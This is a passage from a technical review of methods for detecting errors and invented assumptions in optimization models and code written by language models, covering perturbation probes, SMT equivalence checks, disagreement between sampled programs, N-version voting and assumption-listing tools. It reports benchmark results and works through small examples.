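These probes helped on MAMO-ComplexLP, a benchmark with shorter problems and more isolated constraints. They raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 programs and breaking 2. On the retail problems, its accuracy stayed at 31.1%, although every program now gave a feasible solution. Lian and colleagues explain that most of the remaining incorrect programs solve a different but internally consistent problem, so they respond plausibly to the probes.

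The same model lists the constraints and writes the program, so one misreading can affect both. More importantly for invented assumptions, the probes test only for omissions. The trader's program with *x* ≤ 60 passes all of them. Cutting the room on the stall to 0.1 plants reduces the profit from $260 to 30 cents. Multiplying the profit per fern by 100 raises the total to $18,080, and doing the same for herbs raises it to $20,000. Changing any number from the request has a large effect, as it should, but no probe changes the limit of 60.

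Even if someone spotted the false limit, ReLoop might undo the repair. To protect programs that were already correct, it undoes any repair that changes the best value by more than 4%. Removing *x* ≤ 60 raises that value by 15%, from 260 to 300.

The threshold also causes false alarms. Suppose the trader mentions that the supplier has at most 50 herbs, and the program correctly includes *y* ≤ 50. The best plan contains no herbs, so reducing this limit to 0.05 leaves the profit at $300. Because the change is 0%, ReLoop reports that the constraint is missing. Choosing a different threshold would not help, because Li and Hai prove that for every threshold above zero, some faithful programs fail the test, while a threshold of zero never flags anything.

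### Relations that a faithful program always satisfies

Li and Hai replace the threshold with relations they derive from optimization theory. They treat each number in the text as a *slot* and give it a type: capacity, requirement, rate, cost, reward or ratio. They also record which product or activity the number belongs to, and whether the goal is to maximize or minimize. In the stall example, 100 is a capacity, 3 is the reward for ferns and 2 is the reward for herbs.

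The types are enough to predict some of the program's behaviour. Any selection of plants that fits on a stall with room for 100 also fits on one with room for 120, so extra room can never lower the best profit, whatever the prices are. If the best profit falls when the capacity rises, the program cannot be using that number as a capacity. A reviewer can conclude this without knowing the right answer.

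The main tests are:

| Test | Change to the problem | What a faithful program must do |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Raise or lower one number | Move the best value in the expected direction, or leave it unchanged |
| Curvature | Solve with a limit at three evenly spaced values | Show gains that never grow as the limit loosens |
| Crush | Set a capacity to zero, or a requirement to a huge value | Have no solution, if the reference formulation has none |
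| Prohibitive limit | Make one activity extremely costly | Give the same value as when that activity is forbidden |
| Annihilation | Set every requirement to zero when minimizing cost | Return a cost of exactly zero |
| Exchange | Swap all the numbers of two interchangeable products | Return the same best value |

The curvature test can be justified with the stall. Write *v*(*b*) for the best profit with room for *b* plants. Take the best plan for 80 plants and the best plan for 120, and average them. The average has at most 100 plants and earns the average of the two profits, so the best plan for 100 must earn at least that much:

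*v*(100) ≥ [*v*(80) + *v*(120)] / 2

Averaging can produce half a fern, so Li and Hai run this test on a version of the program that allows fractions.

A program that ignores a number passes both the direction and curvature tests, because they allow the optimal value to stay the same. Tests with extreme values can catch this error. For example, a firm might want to minimize the cost of deliveries by van and bicycle, but the program leaves the cost of vans out of its objective. Raising that cost to a million dollars a trip should have the same effect as banning vans. The faulty program still uses vans, and its total stays lower than it would be under a ban. This test doesn't need a threshold such as 5%, but the software has to pick a price high enough to act as a ban.

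The software runs each test only after confirming that the test's conditions hold. This makes the tests sound, meaning that a faithful program never fails one. Any failure therefore proves that the program departs from the roles in the slots.

### Testing the tests on planted errors

To measure false alarms, Li and Hai used 326 reference models from NL4OPT, a collection of short word problems that people have annotated with formulations. Their tests flagged 0.0% of these models, while their own implementation of ReLoop's threshold probes, without the repair stage, flagged 54.9%. The proofs predict the 0.0%, so it mainly confirms that the software implements the tests correctly. The 54.9% is more informative because it means that constraints with no effect on the best plan are common in ordinary problems.

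They then planted 6,947 errors of eleven kinds, one per program. Five kinds form the core group: reversing a constraint, omitting one, swapping two limits, dropping a term from the objective, and reversing the goal (maximizing instead of minimizing). The battery found 56.1% of these. It caught every reversed goal but only 42.9% of omitted constraints. Auditing one program took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds.

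The threshold probes flagged more of the planted errors, including 86.8% of the omitted constraints. But they also flagged 54.9% of the correct, unaltered programs, so a flag is weak evidence of an error. They flagged programs at the same rate when the only change was to double the whole objective.

Comparing results with an answer key would miss some planted errors. In 1,321 cases, the faulty program still returned the correct best value because the error did not change the result for the particular numbers in the problem. The battery caught 40.4% of these cases by changing the numbers.

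None of the eleven kinds of error is an invented limit that changes the answer, like the limit of 60 ferns. The closest is an added constraint that never has any effect. The 56.1% is therefore not an estimate of how often the battery would catch an invented limit.

The other limit is that the software had access to the annotated reference formulation when checking the conditions for its tests, which nobody would have for a new problem. When Li and Hai removed it, detection across all eleven kinds fell from 44.5% to 29.2%, and detection of omitted constraints fell to zero. The crush test needs a reference to establish that a problem should have no solution, and a program that omits a constraint contains no trace of it. There were still no false alarms on the 326 models.

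### Errors that the battery can never find

Li and Hai also prove that certain errors will pass the battery, such as multiplying the entire objective by a positive number. They call this error harmless because the program still picks the same plan. That holds for a trader who asks what to bring, but the trader in the example asked how much money the stall could make, and doubling the objective would change the answer from $300 to $600.

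Tests also miss an added constraint if it has no effect at any of the numbers tested. For example, a limit of 5,000 ferns makes no difference to a stall with room for 100 or 120, but it would matter if the trader later used the same program for a garden centre.

The least obvious error is a number that is wrong by a constant factor, as when a program confuses units. Suppose the program multiplies every capacity by ten, so that 100 becomes 1,000. If *v*(*b*) is the correct best profit for a capacity *b*, the faulty program returns *v*(10*b*), which is the same curve with a rescaled horizontal axis. Profit still rises with *b*, each extra unit of capacity still adds no more profit than the one before, and zero capacity still gives zero profit. Without a reference formulation, no test that changes only this number can distinguish the faulty program from the correct one.

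The exchange test can sometimes do so, because it swaps two numbers that should play identical roles. If the factor applies to ferns but not to herbs, the swap changes the total. In the experiment, the battery of tests caught 38.8% of tenfold errors in a single number, nearly all through exchange tests. It caught none of the doubled objectives and none of the added constraints that had no effect, as expected from the proofs.

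### The plant stall under three probes

The trader's problem shows that a probe's usefulness depends heavily on which relation it uses. The table gives the best profit in dollars for the faithful program and two faulty ones.

| Program | Original numbers | Room raised to 120 | Rewards swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 300 | 360 | 300 |
| With *x* ≤ 60 | 260 | 300 | 300 |
| With *x* ≤ 60 and *y* ≤ 60 | 260 | 300 | 260 |

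Raising the capacity does not expose the error. Profit rises by $60 in the faithful program and by $40 in the faulty ones, and all pass because the direction test requires only that profit does not fall. Someone who knew the gain should be $60 could spot the error, but they would already have worked out the right answer.

Swapping the rewards, so that herbs earn $3 and ferns $2, exposes the single false limit. The request treats the two plants alike in every other respect, so the best profit should stay the same. But the program with *x* ≤ 60 returns $260 before the swap and $300 after it, when it fills the stall with 100 herbs.

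Adding the false limit *y* ≤ 60 makes the program more wrong but hides the error. After the swap, the best plan is 60 herbs and 40 ferns, which again earns $260. The two false limits are symmetrical, so a symmetry test cannot detect them. A model could easily write such a pair, for instance if it adds a rule that no variety may take up more than 60 places.

Another relation, not in Li and Hai's battery, would expose both faulty programs. The stall has only one limit, so twice the room should bring twice the profit. With room for 200 plants, the faithful program goes from 300 to 600. The program with one false limit goes from 260 to 460 instead of 520, and the program with two reaches only 300, because it caps the stock at 120 plants. But this relation would miss the error if the model had limited ferns to 60% of the room, because the profit would still double exactly. It would also flag some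 faithful programs, such as one that correctly includes the 24 hours in a day, since that number should not double.

The swap test applies only to products that are interchangeable apart from their numbers. When no reference formulation exists, Li and Hai's software has to determine this from the program under test. In that program, the invented limit *x* ≤ 60 restricts ferns and nothing restricts herbs, so the software would not treat the two plants as interchangeable. It would therefore skip the swap test, the only test in the battery that could expose the limit.

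### Where the slots come from

The guarantee of no false alarms assumes that the slots are labeled correctly. If a cost is mislabeled as a capacity, a faithful program will fail the capacity tests, and that failure won't prove that the program is wrong. The labels for the 326 reference models came from the human annotations. For a new problem, a language model has to read the text and assign the labels, which is itself a small formalization task.

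Li and Hai use two passes. In the first, a model extracts the slots, and the software checks that each value appears in the text. In the second, a model writes the program in a restricted format that allows references to the slots but no other numbers, apart from a few structural ones such as 0 and 1.

This format may be more effective against invented numbers than any of the probes. It would reject *x* ≤ 60, because 60 appears nowhere in the trader's request, but it would accept *x* ≤ *y*, an invented rule that ferns cannot outnumber herbs, which needs no new number. With that rule added, the best profit would be $250.

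They tried the whole procedure with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in both roles. On NL4OPT it wrote 562 programs that reached the correct value, and the battery flagged 155 of them. A language model reviewed each case against the problem text, and people then checked every case it had judged a true violation, every uncertain one and a sample of the rest. The 155 flags divide as follows:

- In 5 cases, the flag identified a real error that the correct value had concealed.
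- In 31 cases, the program was unfaithful, but in a different way from the one in the flag. These programs contained invented, meaningless or reversed constraints that happened not to change the value.
- In 119 cases, the extracted slots were to blame. The model had labelled a quantity per unit as a total requirement, for example, or treated a cost in a budget limit as part of the objective.

About one in five of the programs with a correct value was therefore flagged only because a slot was wrong. The guarantee technically holds, since these programs do conflict with their slots, but a user who acted on these flags would be repairing sound programs.

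To fix this, Li and Hai skip a test when the program uses a number in a different place from the one its label implies. The rule cut the flags on programs with correct values from 155 to 13. But the battery then caught only 15.9% of programs with wrong values, down from 27.6%, because in some of the skipped tests the label was right and the program was wrong. When the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the programs, the battery with this rule flagged only one on NL4OPT.

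A language model judge that reads the problem and the program can find more errors than the battery, but it also raises more false alarms. On a panel of 132 planted errors and 60 faithful models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 91.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged 20.0% of the faithful models. The battery caught 47.7% of the errors and flagged no faithful models. Most of the judge's false alarms were for programs that allowed fractional quantities, which the reference models also allowed. Whether quantities can be fractional is itself an unstated assumption, so in some of these cases the judge may have been right and the reference model too loose. Li and Hai suggest acting on the battery's flags first and treating the judge's flags as advice.

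### Comparing the code with the model's own mathematics

A probe tests a program at a few chosen numbers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compare whole sets of plans instead. When a language model answers an optimization problem, it often writes the mathematics first and then the code, and the two should describe the same problem. ORSMT translates both into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, which determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. ("SMT" stands for satisfiability modulo theories.)

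The solver searches for a plan that satisfies the constraints in the mathematics but not those in the code, and then for the reverse. If the trader's mathematics contains only the limit of 100 and the code adds *x* ≤ 60, the first search returns a plan such as 61 ferns and no herbs. If no such plan exists in either direction, the two versions allow exactly the same plans. A further query checks that both objectives rank the plans in the same order.

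Unlike a probe, this method covers every possible plan for the given numbers. It would catch the pair of limits that the swap missed, provided that the mathematics left them out. It handles models whose constraints and objective are linear, or that it can convert to that form. On a test set with one program per problem, it produced a verdict within ten seconds for 94.6% of the programs, but for only 4 of the 14 with a thousand constraints or more.

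Zhang and colleagues applied ORSMT to 3,034 problems from twelve benchmarks, with answers from six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. It proved that the mathematics and code were equivalent in 7,867 of the 18,204 answers and that they were not equivalent in 1,905. Most of the others could not be compared, often because the code crashed or one of the two versions was missing.

ReLoop's execution check, which tests whether a program runs and gets a solution from the solver, passed 1,716 of the 1,905 refuted answers. This is further evidence that a solver's status establishes little. ReLoop's perturbation probes reached a verdict on only 375 of the refuted answers and flagged 324 of them, or 86%. They reached a verdict on at most 428 of the equivalent pairs and flagged 369, or at least 86%. A flag from the probes therefore gave almost no indication of whether the code matched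 the mathematics, though some flags on equivalent pairs may be justified, since the mathematics and the code can leave out the same constraint.

ReLoop's probes test for missing constraints, but extra constraints were more common in the 951 answers for which Zhang and colleagues could compare every constraint. In 546 of these answers, the code added at least one restriction that the mathematics did not imply, and in 415 it left out at least one constraint (some answers did both).

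Larger models gave far fewer answers in which the code contradicted the mathematics. ORSMT found this mismatch in 33.2% of answers from the smallest Qwen model and 3.4% from the largest. Current frontier models are far stronger than either, so they probably make this mistake even less often.

Agreement between the two versions is also only limited evidence of correctness, because ORSMT checks the code against the model's own mathematics. If the model writes "assume at most 60 ferns" into the mathematics and then codes it correctly, ORSMT certifies the match. Only 4,588 of the 7,867 equivalent pairs (58%) had the correct answer.

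Repairs increased agreement between the mathematics and the code much more than they increased correct answers. When the two disagree, ORSMT can discard the code and generate a new program directly from the mathematics, without using a language model. For the smallest Qwen model, this and the reverse procedure raised the share of matching pairs from 25.0% to 93.4%, compared with 67.7% for the largest model unaided, but did not improve the small model's understanding of the problems. Across all six models, the full system, which makes further revisions, raised matches from 43.2% to 88.2% of answers, but correct answers only from 27.1% to 40.2%.

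ORSMT can also test both versions against the original request if someone supplies the request's requirements as formulas. Published reference formulations provide these for some benchmark problems, but for an ordinary request a language model has to propose them, and it could introduce a false limit of 60 ferns at that step too.

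## Programming tasks solved many times and compared

ORSMT compares two parts of a single answer, so an assumption that the model makes early can appear in both. If the model starts again from scratch, it may make a different assumption, and running all the resulting programs on the same input exposes any difference in their outputs, such as the 10 and 13 trips in the crates question. Unlike a probe on a single program, this doesn't require knowing how the output should change when a number changes.

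Valentin and colleagues turned the idea into a measure supported by a proof in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (final version 2026).

### Half the disagreement rate

They treat the model as a random source of programs. For a given task, let *A* and *B* be two programs sampled independently, let *X* be a typical input, and let *f* be the correct program. Then

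error = Pr[*A*(*X*) ≠ *f*(*X*)]

incoherence = Pr[*A*(*X*) ≠ *B*(*X*)]

The error is the chance that a program from the model gives the wrong output on a typical input. Measuring it requires the oracle *f*, but estimating the incoherence requires only running pairs of programs and counting how often their outputs differ.

If *A* and *B* give different outputs for the same input, and only one output is right, then at least one of the programs is wrong. The chance of a disagreement therefore cannot exceed the chance that *A* is wrong plus the chance that *B* is wrong. Both of these equal the error, so

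incoherence ≤ 2 × error

and the error is at least half the incoherence.

Suppose the shelves hold 5 crates, and 70% of a model's programs guess 5 while 30% guess 4. Two programs disagree if one guesses 5 and the other guesses 4, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The error rate must be at least half of that, 0.21, and here it is 0.30. The table compares this with three other cases.

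| The model's programs | Incoherence | Lower bound on error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, 30% share one wrong answer | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 30% right, 70% share one wrong answer | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 30% right, the rest all wrong in different ways | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| All share one wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Swapping the shares in the first row more than doubles the error but does not change the bound. The group sizes are slightly more informative than the disagreement rate. At most one answer can be right, so a 70–30 split means that at least 30% of the programs are wrong. No number of extra samples will reveal the mistake in the last row.

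Valentin and colleagues also show that a checker can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the incoherence is at most ε if ln δ / ln(1 − ε) comparisons, each using a fresh pair of programs and a fresh input, all agree. For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, that is 299 comparisons. Low incoherence does not guarantee low error, though, because the inequality gives only a lower bound on the error.

### Sixteen models on short Python tasks

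Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models current in 2025, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The tasks were short Python problems from two standard benchmarks, 164 from HumanEval and 426 from MBPP. Both benchmarks supply reference programs. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and software ran them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmark's test inputs. To save money, the researchers reused the same ten programs for all the comparisons, so any statistical guarantee covers only those ten, not everything the model might have written.

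According to the abstract, the method finds "about two-thirds of incorrect programs" with no false positives, but the experiment counted tasks rather than programs. Of the tasks on which a model made some error, its programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval, averaged over the models. If each input has only one right output, a disagreement proves that at least one program in the batch is wrong, but it doesn't show which. In the 70–30 case above, the check rightly flags the task, yet a program picked at random has a 70% chance of being correct. A flag can therefore be a false positive for the single program that a user receives.

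When all the programs agreed, the average error was lower but far from zero. It was 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmarks, since a request can be ambiguous or a reference program wrong.

The value of agreement depended heavily on the model. For Meta's small Llama 3 8B, disagreement revealed 92% of the HumanEval tasks with errors, and the expected error was 3% when its programs agreed, compared with 21% overall. For Claude 4 Opus, disagreement revealed only 30%, and the error was 6.0% when its programs agreed, compared with 6.3% overall, so agreement added almost no evidence that they were correct. Model strength alone doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek's R1 had the lowest error of the 16 models on MBPP, and disagreement still revealed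 65% of its faulty tasks. Claude 4 Opus seems to have been unusually consistent, including when it was wrong.

Generating more programs per task reveals more faulty tasks, with diminishing returns. With OpenAI's GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task were enough to reveal 40% of the faulty tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%, while the cost rose from about $2 to $44. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, increased detection from 54% to about 80%. Part of that gain may come from the model making more one-off mistakes, which are the easiest to catch by comparing programs. Testing on 10,000 inputs instead of 100 added only about six percentage points.

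Ranking the 16 models by how many tasks they solved without disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how many they solved without error, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. A developer could use disagreement to compare models on tasks that nobody has solved yet, although a model that kept repeating the same mistakes would rank too high.

### The largest group as a confidence score

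Ravuri (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, proposes a way to choose among programs that disagree, by returning one with the most common behavior. A model writes a batch of programs and, separately, a set of test inputs with no expected outputs. Software runs every program on every input and groups programs with identical outputs. The confidence score is the share of programs in the largest group. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns a program from that group. Otherwise, it declines to answer.

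The method relies on correct programs behaving alike even when their code differs, and on incorrect programs behaving differently from one another. The third row of the table above is the ideal case, where most programs are wrong but the largest group is right. In the second row, the largest group is wrong and scores 0.70.

Ravuri proves that the score is unlikely to reach the threshold by chance. If a behaviour has a true share *C* below the threshold τ, the probability that its share among *n* samples reaches τ is at most

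exp(−*n*[τ ln(τ/*C*) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − *C*))])

With 100 programs, a true share of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.6, the formula gives about 1 in 3,300. But it only limits errors caused by random sampling. If a model writes the wrong value `crates_per_shelf = 4` nine times out of ten, a larger sample only makes that value more certain to score about 0.9.

Ravuri tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, with 50 programs each from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Removing problems that accept several different outputs left 212. A program picked at random was wrong about 65% of the time. With the threshold set for a 2% error rate, the method solved 36.8% of the problems. With a stricter threshold, it answered 15.6% of them (33 problems) and made no errors, but a method with a true error rate of 9% would also get 33 in a row right about 1 time in 20.

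Choosing the threshold also requires an oracle. Ravuri set the thresholds by comparing the results with the benchmark's labels, and they ranged from 0.34 to 0.57 on LiveCodeBench and from 0.70 to 0.84 on HumanEval. A score of 0.60 is above every LiveCodeBench threshold but below every HumanEval one. The difference may be partly because the LiveCodeBench batches mixed two models, while the HumanEval batches came from GPT-4o alone. Someone with a new kind of task and no labelled examples would have little basis for choosing a threshold.

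On HumanEval, four wrong answers scored above the threshold for a 2% error rate, and Ravuri traced all four to misread requests. One task asks for a function that sorts whole numbers by the sum of their digits, without specifying how to handle minus signs. The benchmark treats the first digit of a negative number as negative, so −12 has a digit sum of −1 + 2 = 1. A programmer could just as sensibly ignore the sign and get 3. When Ravuri added a sentence explaining the rule, the model solved the task with high confidence, and similar additions fixed the other three. The score measured agreement among the samples, which in these cases shared an unstated assumption.

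### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Long before language models, engineers also hoped that separate attempts at a program would contain different mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

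In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight versions failed together.

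About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, working separately, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, though nobody had told them so. This is true in exact arithmetic, but their programs had to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, so borderline cases came out differently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance tests. Of these, 27 never failed in a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle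 that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. This mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible trios and found that voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Over half of the original average came from one very bad program with 10,469 failures, which the other two members of a trio could outvote. Voting corrected mistakes made by only one member, but the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs where at least two members were wrong.

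The radar program is a single task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs that 12 models wrote in five languages for 224 contest problems. Among programs that passed basic tests, 66% of pairs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would predict. Some of that overlap may arise only because some inputs are harder than others. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Rewording the prompt made hardly any difference, and no combination beat the best single model.

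These figures probably understate what comparison can detect, because two programs can fail on the same input and still give different outputs. In one of Nogueira and colleagues' problems, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, even though most had the same underlying fault of relying on totals such as the size of a grid and ignoring its layout. Comparing outputs would flag that fault, though a vote may not fix it. An invented constant is harder to catch because every program that uses it in the same calculation returns the same wrong number.

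### Asking a different model

A second program taken from another company's model may still share the first one's errors. The best measurements of how often models make the same mistake come from quizzes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

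Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing models helps so little. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read verdicts from models' internal activity. The average correlation between models was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both would accept 9.8% of them at the higher correlation and 8.2% at the lower. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% would help more than switching families, since it would bring shared errors down to 6.8% even at the higher correlation. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With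 a second kind of classifier, switching families brought no benefit.

True-or-false and multiple-choice questions have few possible wrong answers, so results from them probably overstate how often two programs would produce the same wrong output. The results may be a fair guide to how often programs share an error when the task omits a number with an obvious default, such as an eight-hour working day.

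### When both programs could be right

The bound on the error assumes that each input has one right output. The crates example meets this assumption because the number on a shelf is a matter of fact, so when programs disagree because they invented different facts, at least one is wrong. The assumption fails for the MBPP request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", since one program may sort in ascending order and another in descending order, and both do what the user asked. A whole data analysis involves many more choices of this kind.

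Researchers can disagree about whether a fault comes from an ambiguous specification or a programmer's error, even when the specification is carefully written. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from ambiguity, and blamed the cosine mistake on a poor grasp of numerical analysis. Ron and colleagues found a similar fault in programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but blamed it on an ambiguous specification. Those programs compared a complementary angle instead of the angle itself, which is also equivalent in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases.

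In *ClarifyGPT*, Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) use disagreement between programs to decide when to question the user. Their system samples several programs and runs them on generated inputs. If all the outputs match, it returns one of the programs. If not, it groups the programs by behaviour and has the model compare one from each group and write questions about the differences. For the sorting request, the only question was whether the order should be ascending or descending. The system then adds the user's answers to the request and generates a final program.

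On MBPP, the system flagged 140 of 427 problems and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered them, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. With an existing tool that asks questions about every request, GPT-4 solved 73.8%. The participants could see the benchmark's test cases and expected outputs, so they knew exactly what the program should do. Real users may be less certain, so the gain may be smaller for them.

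Valentin and colleagues used almost the same MBPP problems and the same signal, but counted every disagreement as an error. Some of ClarifyGPT's 140 flags may likewise have come from ordinary bugs in programs written for clear requests, where a question wastes the user's time. Asking is still reasonable, because the user can answer without deciding whether the request was ambiguous or the programs were wrong. If the crates programs return 10 and 13, for example, the user can be asked how many crates a shelf holds. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) also recommends asking for clarification when programs behave very differently, after finding that ambiguous requests made programs less consistent both within and between models. Ravuri reports that in early prototypes on HumanEval, asking a question whenever the confidence score was too low cut unanswered tasks by about a third, with no increase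 in errors.

ClarifyGPT has to generate inputs and compare outputs, so Mu and colleagues consider it unsuitable for programs that take images or files and of limited use for programs that return no value.

It also produces no question when the programs agree, as most of them did on the digit sums of negative numbers. Researchers could measure how often that happens if they knew in advance what each request leaves out. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) could be used for this, because its annotators deleted information from 419 programming tasks and recorded the questions and answers that would restore it. Sampling several programs for each shortened task would show how often they all fill a gap in the same way.

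## Asking a model to list the assumptions in its own code

When all of a model's programs fill a gap with the same assumption, comparing their outputs won't reveal it. But the assumption is still in the code, and a user can ask the model to name it.

In one small experiment, researchers had GPT-4o solve the 164 HumanEval problems and list its three most important assumptions for each. It got 17 problems wrong. About nine of these failures came from a listed assumption that was false or that the code implemented badly, and about three more came from unlisted assumptions. The lists therefore often included the cause of the failure, but nothing distinguished it from the other entries. A reader who didn't know which programs were wrong would have had to find about nine faulty entries among 492.

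### Three conditions for an implicit assumption

Wu designed AssumptionMiner to produce fuller lists, in which each entry points to the lines of code that depend on it. A proposition counts as an *implicit assumption* if it meets three conditions:

1. The request does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the request but lead to meaningfully different code. Wu takes this to mean that the program's observable behaviour differs on at least one input that the request allows.

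This is nearly the same as an unstated assumption, and the 4 in the crates program meets all three conditions.

Wu's own example is a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o wrote seven lines that go through the list once and keep a lookup table of the numbers seen so far. Wu finds four assumptions in them:

- The program returns the positions of the two numbers, not the numbers themselves.
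- It assumes that exactly one pair exists, and returns the first it finds.
- If no pair exists, it returns an empty list.
- It uses a lookup table, which needs more memory than comparing every pair but less time.

The first three clearly qualify. The fourth is less obvious, because a program that compared every pair would usually return the same answer, only more slowly. The outputs differ only when a list contains more than one pair that adds up to the target, which makes the second assumption false. For example, given the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target 5, the lookup table finds 2 and 3 first, while comparing every pair in order finds 1 and 4 first.

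The second assumption is also the only one about a matter of fact. The other three are design choices, and so are most of the assumptions in Wu's six categories:

| Category | What the code settles | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Which inputs it accepts, and what it expects callers to guarantee | 86% |
| Error policy | How it signals a failure | 81% |
| Performance | Which algorithm and data structures it uses | 76% |
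| Data format | What form the output takes | 75% |
| Persistence | Where and how it stores data | 4% |
| Security | How it protects passwords and controls access | 3% |

None of these categories clearly covers a missing fact about the world, such as the number of crates on a shelf. Wu developed them from 30 short programs, and tasks of that kind seldom depend on such facts. Results on this benchmark therefore mainly concern design choices.

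### From the code to a list and back

AssumptionMiner first has a model write the program. It then gives the model the request and the finished code, and prompts it to list every design decision that the request does not require, with at least one realistic alternative for each. The model returns a set of records, each with a category, a description, a reason for the choice, the alternatives, and ratings of confidence and severity. The stated reason is a reconstruction, since the second prompt contains no information about how the model came to write the code.

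The software then links each record to particular lines. It converts the code into a *syntax tree*, which represents a program as nested parts such as functions, loops and assignments. It searches the parts that suit the record's category for words from the record, then selects the smallest part that contains the matches. Wu counts a link as correct if at least half of the lines covered by either the link or the reference are covered by both. On 109 assumptions whose line references people had checked, 56.9% of the links were correct. A plain keyword search got 60.6%, though its regions fitted less tightly on average. Using the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to locate the lines got 64.2%.

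When a developer changes a recorded assumption, a model rewrites only the linked lines, using the new assumption and five lines of context on each side. With GPT-4o on 180 programs, this changed about 24% of the text, compared with 31% when the model edited the whole program and 55% when it wrote a new one. But only 83.3% of the revised programs compiled, whereas all the programs from the other two methods did. Most failures occurred because changing one assumption left the code for another out of date. In a login program, replacing the weak password-scrambling method MD5 with the stronger bcrypt can break the lines that deal with a wrong password. Wu did not test whether the programs that compiled did what the developer wanted.

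### Scoring the lists

The benchmark has 180 ambiguous programming tasks and 676 reference assumptions, a mean of 3.8 per task. Thirty tasks are new, and the rest come from HumanEval and MBPP. Two measures describe how well a list matches the reference:

precision = matches / assumptions listed

recall = matches / assumptions in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Spurious entries in a list lower its precision, and missing entries lower its recall. F1 is high only if both are high. Wu's best system without GPT-4o combined the lists from two open models and had a precision of 0.810, a recall of 0.823 and an F1 of 0.816.

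That score only requires the categories to match. If the reference records that the program returns an empty list when no pair exists, a listed assumption that it raises an error would still match, because both concern error policy. The score is also easy to reach without reading any code. Given the shares in the table, a program that listed one assumption from each of the four common categories for every task would get 0.86 + 0.81 + 0.76 + 0.75 = 3.18 matches per task, for an F1 of about 0.82.

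The stricter score is more informative because it also requires the description to be close in meaning to the reference description. On this score, the combined system's F1 falls to 0.66, which means the lists missed about 225 of the 676 reference decisions and contained a similar number of entries that matched none. The score is imperfect because software judges whether two descriptions name the same decision, and it agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs. The two models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

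GPT-4o produced all the reference lists, using the same prompt as AssumptionMiner, so GPT-4o's own strict score of 0.81 partly measures its agreement with itself. Wu and another developer checked the 111 entries for the 30 new tasks. They removed two, corrected eight categories and added none. Nobody checked the other 567 entries. A system is not penalized for missing an assumption that GPT-4o also missed when it made the reference lists.

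### Missed and spurious entries

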